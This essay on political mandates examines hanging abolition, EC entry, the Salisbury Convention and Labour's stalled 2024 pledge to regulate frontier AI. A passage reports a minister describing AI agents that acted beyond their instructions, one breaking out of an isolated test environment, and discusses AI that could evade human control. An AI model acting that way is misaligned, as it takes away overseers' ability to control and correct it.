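Britain's Homicide Act of 1957 kept the death penalty for some murders, such as shootings and the killing of police officers, but not for others, such as poisoning. Before the election of October 1964, Labour said it would leave abolition to a free vote, in which parties do not tell their MPs how to vote. The main campaign against hanging asked its members to keep the subject out of the election because it might embarrass Labour candidates. So the choice was foreseeable, and some of the people who most wanted abolition avoided putting it to voters. In December 1964 the new Commons backed abolition by 355 votes to 170.

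Henry Brooke, a former Conservative home secretary, had a time limit added to the bill. Under section 4 of the *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty) Act 1965*, abolition would lapse on 31 July 1970, and the 1957 law would return, unless both Houses voted to keep it. Abolitionists therefore had to win again in both Houses after several years of evidence. Before that vote, there was a general election in March 1966. Sydney Silverman, the Labour MP behind the bill, faced a pro-hanging independent whose niece the Moors murderers had killed. The independent won over 5,000 votes, but Silverman doubled his majority. One constituency proves little about national opinion, but voters there could at least choose between candidates who disagreed about hanging.

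The government held the confirming votes in December 1969, more than seven months before the deadline. Quintin Hogg, the Conservative spokesman on home affairs, moved a motion of censure, recorded in Hansard's *Capital Punishment*. Hogg accepted that MPs could vote against public opinion on a matter of conscience, but thought such a decision needed "the maximum moral authority behind it". The government had given eight days' notice and would not wait for the 1969 murder figures. Shirley Williams replied for the government that the Act set a deadline but no earliest date. She was right about the law, but ministers had also agreed in cabinet that they wanted the question settled before the next election. MPs rejected Hogg's motion on party lines.

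The next day the home secretary, James Callaghan, responded to a poll that the *Daily Express* had headlined as 84% support for hanging. According to Hansard's *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty)*, he said that only 29% wanted hanging for all murders, while 55% wanted it for certain categories of murder and 13% wanted abolition. He doubted that the 55% knew Parliament had tried categories in 1957, with results that he said had disgusted the judges. He admitted that most constituents favoured hanging in some form, but said Parliament sometimes had to "act in advance of public opinion and give a lead". The Conservative MP Duncan Sandys took the delegate's side, arguing that MPs could not dismiss the firm views of the majority, according to The Sunday Post's *Hanging outlawed to cheers in Commons*. The Commons made abolition permanent by 343 votes to 185, with all three party leaders in favour.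 The Lords agreed, although Hansard's *Murder (Abolition of Death Penalty) Act* shows that peers had tabled amendments to wait for the 1969 figures or extend the trial until 1973.

The strict argument implies that abolishing hanging was illegitimate, because no government had promised it and most people opposed it. That seems too harsh. MPs voted freely, did so twice with an election in between, and gave their reasons in public. Hogg also conceded that any later Parliament could bring hanging back, though MPs defeated every attempt to do so. Abolition was easier to reverse than keeping the penalty, because a wrongful hanging cannot be undone.

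The early vote is harder to defend. The next general election came in June 1970, six weeks before the deadline. If ministers had waited, voters would have gone to the polls with the question still open, and the new Parliament could have decided it.

### Joining Europe, 1970 to 1975

The Conservative manifesto of 1970 promised only to negotiate with the European Communities. But Heath said in May that year that enlargement needed the "full-hearted consent of the parliaments and peoples" of the new members. The Spectator's *Without consent* later held these words against him. He had set a higher standard than the constitution required, and he never met it. Polls in the autumn of 1971 showed a clear majority against entry, according to The Spectator (1971). The government's majority on the membership bill fell to eight at one stage. In April 1972 Heath refused to hold a referendum, although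 an MP pointed out that all the other applicants were holding one (Hansard (1972)). Britain joined in January 1973.

Labour's manifesto of February 1974 complained that Heath had taken Britain into the European Economic Community (EEC) "without the consent of the British people". According to *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (Miller, 2015), Labour first promised to renegotiate the terms and then hold either an election or a consultative referendum, but in October 1974 it promised a vote that would bind the government. On 5 June 1975, 67.2% voted to stay, on a turnout of 64.5% (Arch, 2019).

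The 1975 referendum was much better evidence of consent than any general election could have been, because people answered one question and the margin was two to one. But the question was whether to stay. Britain had been a member for two and a half years, leaving would have had drawbacks, and the government recommended a Yes. Some people had presumably come to support membership since 1971, and others may have voted to avoid more upheaval. The outcome might have been different if Heath had held a referendum before joining. Norway did so in 1972, and its voters rejected membership. The 1975 vote gave membership the consent it had lacked, but it does not show that Heath was entitled to go ahead without it.

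Opponents had also overstated how final the decision was. Both The Spectator and Tuck called entry irrevocable, but Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left in 2020. Arch notes that the 17.4 million votes to leave almost exactly matched the number of votes to stay in 1975. Leaving took more than three years of negotiation and did not return the country to its position in 1972. How reversible a decision is therefore depends mostly on how long reversing it would take and what would be lost in the process.

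### Five tests for an unpromised decision

Thatcher asked in 1975 which kinds of measure should go to a popular vote, once one had. The obvious answer was constitutional changes, but she thought these hard to define in a country that relies so much on convention. Sorting decisions by subject has the same problem with AI, where a rule about testing software and a rule about who may build a superintelligence would both count as technology policy. It seems better to look at what the decision would do, and when:

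- Stakes: how much a mistake would cost, and whether the people who bear the cost could avoid it. A decision that shifts power away from voters has high stakes even if nobody is hurt at first.
- Reversibility: whether the next Parliament could undo the decision, how expensive that would be, and whether people would end up roughly where they started.
- Foreseeability: whether parties could have put the choice to voters at the last election.
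- Depth of disagreement: whether people would still be divided after hearing the evidence, because they value different things.
- Time to the next election: how soon voters can judge the decision, and whether it could wait until then.

These factors matter in different ways, so a government should not add them up like points. Stakes and reversibility matter most, since they determine how bad it would be to act without consent, and deep disagreement makes it worse. Foreseeability mainly affects how much a government has to explain. A party that kept quiet about a choice it saw coming deserves less trust than one surprised by a new event. But surprise does not make consent less important when the decision is permanent, even though the last election could not have supplied it. The time to the next election affects how a government should seek consent. If voters will choose soon and waiting would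 do little harm, the government should wait and put the matter in its manifesto.

When a decision is easy to reverse, an ordinary law with published reasons is enough. When the stakes are high but the decision can still be reversed, the government should add an expiry date and a second vote, preferably after an election. A high-stakes decision that is hard to reverse should have explicit consent first, through a prominent manifesto commitment or a referendum. Theorists such as Hélène Landemore and Cristina Lafont disagree about whether a randomly chosen assembly could give that consent. The table shows how these tests apply to the two historical decisions and to three decisions about AI in Britain.

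| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Foreseeable at the last election | Disagreement | Next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending hanging, 1965 | Life or death for a few | High, with automatic expiry | Yes | Deep | 1966 |
| Joining the European Communities, 1973 | High for everyone | Possible but slow and costly | Yes | Deep, within parties too | 1974 |
| A model-testing law | Moderate | High | Yes | Shallow among the public | By August 2029 |
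| A ban on superintelligence | Very high | Easy in law, harder in practice | Partly | Deep among experts | By August 2029 |
| Letting frontier development proceed | Very high | Falling over time | Yes | Deep | By August 2029 |

The weakness of any such scheme is that governments will apply it to themselves. Heath judged that the country had talked enough, and the 1969 cabinet that the time was right for a vote. Section 4 of the 1965 Act was useful because it left less to ministers' judgement, letting them choose when to hold the second vote but not whether to hold it.

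### A model-testing law

Suppose Parliament required developers to submit their most capable models for government tests before release. If the law proved clumsy, Parliament could repeal it, and developers could then release whatever the tests had held up. The mistake would have caused some delay and expense, and people would have missed out on whatever the delayed models could have done for them. Because the law could be repealed and Labour's 2024 pledge of binding rules gave voters some notice, ordinary legislation is enough.

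An American law of the same kind would be harder to undo, because repeal would need the House, the president and usually 60 senators. Congress got no mandate for testing from the midterms and could easily get the details wrong. An expiry date after, say, four years would make sense, because the law would then lapse unless Congress voted to renew it.

### A national ban on superintelligence

A ban is no longer a fringe idea. Rost notes that the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026 and that more than 133,000 people had signed a statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. Supporters fear a catastrophe that nobody could correct, while opponents point to the medical and scientific advances that a ban would delay. Experts disagree about the risk, the benefits and whether anyone could build such a system soon. Most voters had probably not considered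 any of this when they last voted.

Parliament could lift a ban quickly, but the ban's effects might last. London-based Google DeepMind could move research abroad, and the researchers might not come back. A ban in one country would also do little to stop work in others, so Britain might lose a lot without becoming much safer.

A permanent ban should therefore wait until a party has campaigned on it and won. A temporary one is easier to justify, and the 1965 Act is a good model. The ban could lapse after five years unless both Houses renewed it, with the renewal vote held after a general election. Ministers should not be able to bring that vote forward, as they did in 1969. Like the suspension of hanging, a temporary ban would prevent the less reversible outcome while people made up their minds. The parallel is limited, though, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, whereas Parliament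 in 1965 knew what an execution was.

### Letting frontier development proceed

Most governments have not stopped companies from building ever more capable models. Lazar and Pascal argue that artificial general intelligence needs "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", meaning the public should decide whether to build it at all before officials work out how to make it safer. They mention human cloning as a technology whose development societies chose to restrain.

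A liberal would object that the strict argument concerns power over citizens, and a company doing research exercises none. People may do what the law does not forbid, and inventing the telephone did not require an electoral mandate. This is a good answer for most products, but it is weaker for a system that would affect people who never bought it, and weaker still if the system might gain powers that citizens could not take back. On Pettit's view, a private company with such powers would dominate people even if it treated them well.

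By the five tests, this decision needs consent most, and it has received very little. The stakes are at least as high as those of a ban, and each release that people can copy or come to depend on makes the decision harder to reverse. Parties could have raised the question in 2024, and American candidates could have raised it in 2026. The lack of consent does not oblige governments to halt development tomorrow, because a sudden permanent halt would also lack consent and would burden people whom nobody had consulted.

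Part of the difficulty is that nobody makes this decision on a particular day. Joining the European Communities had a date, a treaty and a vote in the Commons. Frontier development proceeds one model at a time, each only somewhat more capable than the last, so there is never an obvious moment to ask the public. Parliament could create one by setting a level of capability above which permission to continue would lapse unless both Houses renewed it. This would work like section 4 of the 1965 Act, but with a capability threshold instead of a date. Officials would have to be able to measure capability reliably, and companies would have an incentive to keep their measured results just under the threshold. Because MPs would be voting, this would not amount to consent from the public, but ministers would have to defend the choice openly, and voters would know which MPs had voted to continue.

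## Manifesto promises and the Salisbury Convention

A party that wants explicit consent for a decision can promise it in a manifesto and win the election. Under the Salisbury Convention, Britain's unelected House of Lords does not block a government bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto. No other British rule gives a mandate as much practical effect, so it matters whether the convention covers Labour's 2024 promise to regulate the companies building the most powerful AI models.

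### From rejecting bills to letting them through

The convention grew out of an argument for the opposite behaviour. The third Marquess of Salisbury, Conservative prime minister three times between 1885 and 1902, held that the Commons and the people did not always agree, so the Lords should reject especially contentious bills, usually constitutional ones, and let voters settle the matter at an election. Historians call this the referendal theory because it treats the next election as, in effect, a referendum on the rejected bill. Bruno's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention*, a set of research papers for the independent "crossbench" peers, links the theory to Salisbury's wish to keep the Lords influential as more men gained the vote.

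In 1893 the Lords rejected Gladstone's bill for Irish self-government by 419 votes to 41. The Liberals lost the next election, in 1895, which let Conservatives claim that the peers had understood the country better than MPs had. The theory's flaw was that an unelected chamber decided when voters needed consulting, and its Conservative majority rarely thought they did when Conservatives were in office.

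In 1945 Labour won a Commons majority of 146 but faced a House of Lords full of Conservative hereditary peers. Viscount Cranborne led those peers, and Viscount Addison led the small Labour group. That August, Cranborne told the Lords that voters had elected Labour knowing what it proposed, and that it would be "constitutionally wrong" to oppose measures put to them so recently. He reserved the right to resist anything outside Labour's programme. Cranborne was using the idea of a mandate to justify passing bills, whereas his grandfather, the third Marquess of Salisbury, had used it to justify rejecting bills that lacked one.

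### What the convention requires

A joint committee of both Houses set out the modern version in 2006. A bill that carries out a manifesto commitment:

- gets a second reading, which is the vote on whether to accept a bill in principle;
- does not face wrecking amendments, meaning changes that defeat the manifesto intention behind the bill;
- goes back to the Commons in reasonable time, so that MPs can consider the bill and any changes the Lords propose.

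Both Houses approved the committee's report in January 2007 without a vote against. The 1945 understanding was a deal between two parties, but the committee found that the whole House now recognised the convention. The convention also covers bills that start in the Lords.

The convention lets peers amend a manifesto bill as long as they do not wreck it, and they use this freedom more than they used to. Bruno found that 7 of 71 bills went back and forth between the Houses in the 2012–13 session, and 18 of 112 in 2022–23.

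Nobody has the job of deciding what counts as a manifesto bill. The joint committee declined to define one, and so did the government in its evidence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Salisbury-Addison Convention* (2017). The government argued that a bill's subject and the debate on it make the answer clear in most cases. In practice, a minister claims the convention's protection, peers accept or dispute the claim, and the House votes. If peers get it wrong, the remedy is political. Baroness Smith of Basildon, then leader of the Labour peers, thought letting a court decide would be a highly undesirable intrusion on Parliament.

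### Vague pledges, coalitions and new prime ministers

Labour's 2005 manifesto made a general commitment to reform jury trials. When the government brought in a bill to hold some fraud trials without a jury, Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers voted in 2007 to delay its second reading by six months, which defeated the bill. They argued that the commitment was vague and that no one reading it would have expected the bill to go so far. Smith called this the only time since 2006 that peers had arguably broken the convention. She thought the Lords would always respect an unambiguous promise from a government with a Commons majority, and would give a general statement some weight, though perhaps less.

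The convention is harder to apply to coalitions because the parties write their joint programme after the election. The Constitution Committee concluded in 2014 that a coalition agreement does not have a mandate in the way a manifesto does, so the convention does not strictly apply to it. But if every party in the coalition had made much the same promise, the convention should still protect that promise.

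When Theresa May lost her majority in 2017, the parties disagreed about whether the convention applied to minority governments. The government's leader in the Lords, Baroness Evans, thought it still did, because the Commons had voted for the government's programme. Smith thought this was far from clear. A government short of votes has to drop or dilute some of its promises to win support from other parties, without asking voters.

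The convention seems to keep protecting a party's manifesto promises after a change of prime minister, because the promises belong to the party. A new leader can still ignore those promises, and the convention does not protect the leader's own new policies. In 2022 Liz Truss lifted the ban on fracking, which the 2019 Conservative manifesto had promised to keep unless science showed that fracking was safe. Rishi Sunak restored the ban a few weeks later. Neither had led the party at an election.

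### Does it matter that few people read manifestos?

A royal commission on Lords reform, chaired by Lord Wakeham, rejected much of this reasoning in 2000. It pointed out that only a tiny minority of voters read manifestos, that hardly anyone agrees with every sentence of one, and that an election result is rarely evidence of support for a particular policy. Circumstances also change, so a bill in the third or fourth year of a Parliament may differ a lot from what was promised. The commission thought it unreasonable to protect one bill over another simply because it was closer to the manifesto.

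The commission's description of voters seems accurate, but voters can benefit from a manifesto without reading it. Journalists and rival parties read it, attack its worst parts during the campaign, and complain later if the government breaks its word. This scrutiny works well for a promise that dominates a campaign, such as nationalising the coal mines in 1945, but badly for one sentence in a document of more than a hundred pages, such as Labour's AI pledge in 2024.

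The political scientist Meg Russell argues instead that whether a measure was in the manifesto matters less than the general risk an unelected House runs when it challenges an elected one. The 2006 committee had likewise noticed that the Lords now gave a second reading to nearly all government bills, whether or not they were in the manifesto. Peers regard this presumption as weaker than the convention. The committee named free votes as one case in which peers might depart from the presumption, but gave no others.

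If Russell is right, the Wakeham objection weakens the theory of the mandate but has little effect on what the Lords do. A manifesto promise would then matter in the rare case when peers are angry enough to consider rejecting a bill outright, or when they argue over whether an amendment goes too far.

### How often governments keep their promises

A rule that gives promises special weight would make little sense if governments routinely broke them. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), by Robert Thomson and colleagues, tested whether they do and was the first large comparison to use common definitions. It covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, and counted a statement as a pledge only if researchers could later check whether it was fulfilled.

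The results challenge the common view that parties break their promises. Parties that entered government were significantly more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not. Parties governing alone had the highest fulfilment rates, with or without a parliamentary majority. Within coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be fulfilled if the party held the prime ministership or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. An earlier review by François Pétry and Benoît Collette (2009) found that parties fulfilled 67% of their pledges on average across studies from North America and Europe. In Britain, Terry Royed (1996) found that the Thatcher governments carried out more than 80% of their pledges at least in part.

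These studies count every promise equally, whether it is to hold a review or to create a regulator. A government can therefore score well overall even if it drops its most important pledge.

Germany shows how the link between promise and policy works where single-party government is rare. After the election of February 2025, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats negotiated a 144-page coalition agreement. The Social Democrats put it to their members, and 84.6% of those voting approved it, on a turnout of 56%. Those members were a small fraction of the electorate, and other voters had no say on the final text. But Germans expect coalitions, and a detailed public agreement gives them something to check the government against. The agreement has no special protection in the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, which can oppose the coalition's bills like any others. A British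 coalition agreement would have a similar formal status, but the government could rely on the Lords' habit of giving its bills a second reading.

Labour governs alone with a large majority, which puts it among the governments with the best record of keeping their pledges. It cannot blame a coalition partner or a lack of votes if it fails to keep its pledge on AI.

### What happened to Labour's AI pledge

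Labour's pledge of binding regulation was fairly precise for a manifesto. The party said which companies it would regulate and that the aim was the safe development and use of AI, but it didn't say what the companies would have to do, who would enforce the rules, or when.

The first King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out the government's programme, came two weeks after the election. In it, ministers said they would seek to introduce appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but their list of about 40 bills included no such bill. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that they had put off the AI bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. That December, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and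 reminded colleagues that the legislation was a promise to the public.

In January 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, responded to a request for a timetable by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 2026 King's Speech, which opened the new session, included no bill for frontier developers either. On 16 July a peer complained in the Lords that the government seemed to have a "wait and see" attitude to AI. The minister replying pointed to a planned bill on regulation for growth and said it was best to write rules for each sector (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

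Burnham replaced Starmer the same month, in what Naughton's *The six principles of AI* (2026) had called a "coronation". There was no general election, so the government still had the Commons majority and manifesto from Labour's 2024 win.

### The superintelligence bill

On 8 September 2026, without waiting for ministers, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the text. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it covers AI that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence, and require the government to seek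 a worldwide ban.

The definition is based on loss of control rather than intelligence. A model could far exceed human experts in mathematics without being banned if people could still reliably stop it. This avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence, but regulators would have to judge whether people could reliably stop a system that did not yet exist.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They are a small share of the two Houses, which together have well over a thousand members. More parliamentarians support a milder position. Sobel counted over 125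 behind ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is close to what Labour promised in 2024.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament listed it for second reading on 13 November, but backbench bills seldom become law without the government's support, because ministers control most of the debating time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not rule out narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

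### Would the Lords have to let an AI bill through?

The answer depends on who introduces the bill and on how closely it matches the 2024 wording.

| Measure | Did Labour promise it in 2024? | Position in the Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill imposing binding duties on frontier developers | Yes | The convention applies |
| Government bill banning superintelligence | Arguable | Peers could dispute the convention but would probably allow a second reading |
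| Government bill regulating AI in every sector | Only the part on frontier developers | Usual second reading |
| Sobel's bill | It is not a government bill | No protection |
| Regulations that ministers make later under an AI law | They might carry out the promise | The convention does not apply, though peers rarely reject regulations |

A government bill on frontier safety would have a strong claim to protection under the Salisbury Convention. Labour's pledge identifies the companies and says that the rules will be binding, so peers could not call it as vague as the 2005 commitment on juries. The pledge has also not become outdated, because "the most powerful AI models" means whichever models are most powerful at the time. An amendment that made the safety tests voluntary would be a wrecking amendment, because binding rules distinguished Labour's promise from the existing arrangements.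 An amendment that set the threshold so high that no company met it would also wreck the bill.

Peers could still try to change the size of fines or which regulator enforces the rules, because Labour promised nothing on either. They could also try to add duties that the government does not want, as they have done over AI and copyright. Ministers would probably leave the technical details, which matter most to developers, to later regulations, and Smith told the Constitution Committee that the convention does not cover regulations.

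Whether a ban would deliver the manifesto promise is more doubtful. Sobel thinks it would, with some reason, since regulation often includes prohibitions, such as a rule against selling unsafe medicines. But Labour promised the "safe development and use" of AI models, which most readers would take to mean that development continues under rules. Opponents in the Lords could argue, almost word for word as in 2007, that the bill went beyond anything voters could have expected.

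They would have a point, but it would not necessarily justify rejecting the bill. The presumption in favour of a second reading would probably get a government ban through that stage, and peers could then propose an expiry date or a narrower definition. If they replaced the ban with a licensing system, ministers would struggle to call this a wrecking amendment, because licensing would still be binding regulation of the same few companies.

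### Does a promise oblige a government to act?

A manifesto promise does not bind a government in law. In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler asked the High Court to hold Labour to its 2005 promise of a referendum on the European constitution, after the government had signed the Lisbon Treaty instead. The judges said such promises belonged "in the realm of politics, not of the courts". The Law Lords had gone further in 1981, when they told the Greater London Council that it was wrong to treat a manifesto promise to cut fares as binding whatever the cost. Judges have thus taken a view close to Burke's, that elected people should keep using their judgement after they win.

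The Salisbury Convention restrains only the House of Lords, so it does not make a government keep its manifesto promises on AI. Peers must not wreck a bill that carries out one of those promises, but no rule requires ministers to introduce such a bill.

A political duty remains to keep the promise or explain why not, and Narayan has offered several explanations. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan told a meeting at Labour's 2026 conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

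John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Developers may train models on material they own or have licensed. A developer that copies without permission risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The law also covers only copying that happens in Britain. Getty Images dropped its claim over training against the AI company Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. The government is paying for AI infrastructure, so the shortage of computing power may not last.

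These points answer Sobel, but they have little bearing on the manifesto promise. Labour's promise was about companies whose models British people use, and most of those companies train them abroad. The copyright position and the lack of data centres were also already known in 2024, so neither counts as a change of circumstances.

Ministers have also argued that existing rules already apply to AI at the point of use, such as in a hospital or a bank. That is reasonable for many risks, but it does not help with the incidents Narayan described to MPs in September, in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions and in one case broke out of an isolated test environment. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) noted that all of these incidents arose in testing or development, before there was any point of use for a sector's regulator to supervise. He added that existing security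 practices would almost certainly have prevented them. That is at least as good a reason to make the practices compulsory as to leave them to guidance.

A more persuasive argument is that laws are useless without people who can enforce them. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the AI Security Institute with the four factory inspectors of 1833, whom the state appointed because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little. The comparison supports building up the Institute's expertise. But Parliament created those inspectors through an Act that gave them the power to enter factories, whereas the Institute still depends on developers' cooperation.

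By the end of November the government was describing the danger in much more serious terms. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports Burnham's warning that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they managed risks. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent. He committed to passing only the cyber security bill, to which ministers had already added powers over AI developers. If those powers become law, a researcher counting pledges might score Labour's promise as partly kept.

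Burnham has a fair case that a treaty would achieve more than a national law, because most frontier developers are outside British control. But he could pursue both, and Britain might be more convincing in asking other countries to adopt binding rules if it had its own. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he told MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", though voters who noticed Labour's pledge in 2024 might have thought the conversation had already begun.

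Labour could still keep the promise before the next election. If a party puts a ban in its next manifesto, it will need to word the ban precisely enough that peers cannot say the country voted for something else.

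## What upper chambers may do

The Salisbury Convention protects only bills that carry out a government's promises, and governments have promised very little about AI. An upper chamber (the second house of a legislature) can amend, delay or reject any other bill, or hold an inquiry into its subject.

A committee can hold an inquiry without a bill, which is useful when a government has decided to do nothing. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Ministers have two months to answer such a report, so a committee can get reasons from a government. But ministers may reject the whole report, and the committee cannot make them act.

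### How a British bill moves between the Houses

A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses have agreed on the same text. If one House changes a bill that the other has passed, the bill goes back to the other House, which can accept the change, reject it or propose something else. The bill may go back and forth several times, which parliamentarians call ping-pong. If one House insists on an amendment, the other insists on rejecting it, and neither offers an alternative, the whole bill falls. Both sides usually try hard to avoid this situation, known as "double insistence".

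The Commons also claims the final say over taxing and spending. When a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Speaker tells MPs that it engages their "financial privilege". MPs can waive the privilege and accept the amendment. If they reject it, they give the cost as their only reason, and by convention peers do not send the same amendment back, though they may send a different one. In practice the rule helps a government defeat amendments it dislikes without preventing it from accepting others.

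The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let MPs pass some bills without the Lords at all. The Institute for Government gives the rationale, which is that peers may ask the Commons to think again but the elected House should eventually get its way. A money bill, which deals only with matters such as tax and spending, can become law a month after it reaches the Lords. For most other bills, the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) lists these conditions:

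- MPs pass the same bill in two successive sessions of Parliament.
- At least a year separates the bill's Commons second reading in the first session from its third reading in the second.
- The bill reaches the Lords at least a month before each session ends.

Together these requirements delay a bill by at least 13 months. The 1911 Act required three sessions and two years until the *Parliament Act 1949* shortened the wait. Governments have used the procedure for ordinary bills only seven times, but peers know it exists and often give way early, though nobody can count how often.

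The Acts do not apply to a bill that begins in the Lords, or to one that would extend a Parliament beyond five years. So peers can still veto an attempt by MPs to postpone their own election. Most other arguments about unpromised laws rely on that election as a check.

A delay of 13 months matters most late in a Parliament. The present Parliament must end by July 2029, so if a bill has its Commons second reading after about June 2028, peers can keep it from becoming law until after the next general election. For a bill that nobody promised, this gives them something close to the power that the third Marquess of Salisbury claimed, but only in a government's last year.

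Peers can also stop a bill without voting against it. In June 2025, MPs passed a bill to legalise assisted dying by 314 votes to 291 on a free vote. It fell when the session closed in spring 2026 because it had run out of time in the Lords (England, 2026, *The assisted dying bill*). In principle, MPs could use the Parliament Acts for a backbench bill like this one, or for Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but no backbench bill has ever become law that way.

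### Two upper houses that demanded an election

In 1909 the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget with new taxes on high incomes and land, partly to pay for old age pensions and warships. The House of Lords had not rejected a budget for more than two centuries. On 30 November the Lords, which had a Conservative majority, voted by 350 to 75 to withhold consent until the government had put the budget to "the judgment of the country".

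The Liberals lost their large majority in the election of January 1910 and ended up with almost the same number of seats as the Conservatives, who had won more votes. The Liberals stayed in office with Labour and Irish Nationalist support, and the Lords then let the budget through. The Irish party had disliked the budget but wanted to end the Lords' veto, which stood in the way of Irish self-government. A second election that December, over the veto itself, produced nearly the same result. The Lords passed the Parliament Act in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114, after learning that the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote its opponents.

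The two elections settled who would govern and which House would prevail. They did not show that most people wanted the land taxes, and Lloyd George's own government abolished them in 1920.

In Canada, Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservative government signed a free trade agreement with the United States in January 1988. Mulroney had opposed free trade when he ran for his party's leadership in 1983, and the election he won in 1984 was not about it. The opposition Liberals still had a majority in the Senate, which prime ministers appoint. In July their leader, John Turner, asked Liberal senators to delay the bill implementing the agreement until after an election.

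The agreement dominated the campaign that autumn. The parties took opposite sides and voters could hardly have missed the issue, so this was about as close as a general election usually comes to a vote on one subject. Even so, the Liberals and the New Democrats, who both opposed the agreement, won about 52% of the vote between them, while Mulroney won 169 of 295 seats with 43%. The Senate accepted the result and passed a new bill on 30 December, two days before the agreement took effect.

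In both countries, as in 1893, the opposition party controlled the upper house and already disliked the measure. The demand for an election was still useful, more so in Canada, where it gave voters a say on a question that the previous election had not raised. But an election forced over AI would settle little unless the main parties disagreed about AI and people based their votes on the issue. In the American midterms, neither was generally true of rules for AI models.

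### Copyright and AI training, 2025

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. A government consultation on the subject ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026). Ministers said they preferred to let developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out, a proposal Labour had not put to voters.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered subjects such as data sharing and open banking, was already in Parliament, where it had started in the Lords. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, used it to argue that creators could not enforce their rights without knowing whose work companies had taken. Her first set of clauses required the operators of AI models and web crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to follow British copyright law and disclose what they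 had copied. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, would enforce these rules. Peers approved the clauses on 28 January 2025 in a vote on a linked amendment about what the Commissioner's reports should cover.

MPs took the clauses out in committee in March and later voted down a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore them, as Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* reports. The government then offered to report on copyright and AI within 12 months of the bill becoming law. Kidron replied with three versions, each asking for less than the one before. The UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason* gives their full text:

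- Amendment 49B told ministers to present regulations within 12 months. Companies would have to publish enough about their training data for owners to identify every work of theirs that had been used, and would have to name their crawlers. Breaking the rules could bring financial penalties.
- Amendment 49D also required regulations, but only within six months of the government's own report, and it left enforcement to ministers.
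- Amendment 49F dropped the regulations. It asked for a statement to MPs and a draft bill within three months of the report.

All three covered any company with a significant number of British users, wherever it had trained its model. This was the gap in existing law that the developers' critics most wanted to close.

The Lords figures in the table come from the official record, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons figure for 14 May comes from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025), and the figure for 22 May from its companion page. The 3 June figure comes from Vaz (2025), by a Labour MP. The last Commons figure comes from TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) and is a count of MPs' names, which can differ from the official total by a few votes.

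| Date in 2025 | House | Question | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Add Kidron's first clauses | 145 to 126 |
| 12 May | Lords | Add 49B | 272 to 125 |
| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | Lords | Add 49D | 289 to 118 |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | 195 to 124 |
| 2 June | Lords | Add 49F | 242 to 116 |
| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | 317 to 185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221 to 116 |
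| 10 June | Commons | Insist on rejecting 49F and offer government amendments | 303 to 189 |
| 11 June | Lords | Accept the government amendments | No vote |

MPs rejected 49B and 49D on grounds of financial privilege and gave no other reason. Enforcing them would cost money because a regulator would have to check on the companies. Kidron thought the bar for claiming the privilege was very low. For 49F, which involved no regulator, the Commons instead said that the proposed statement was unnecessary, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

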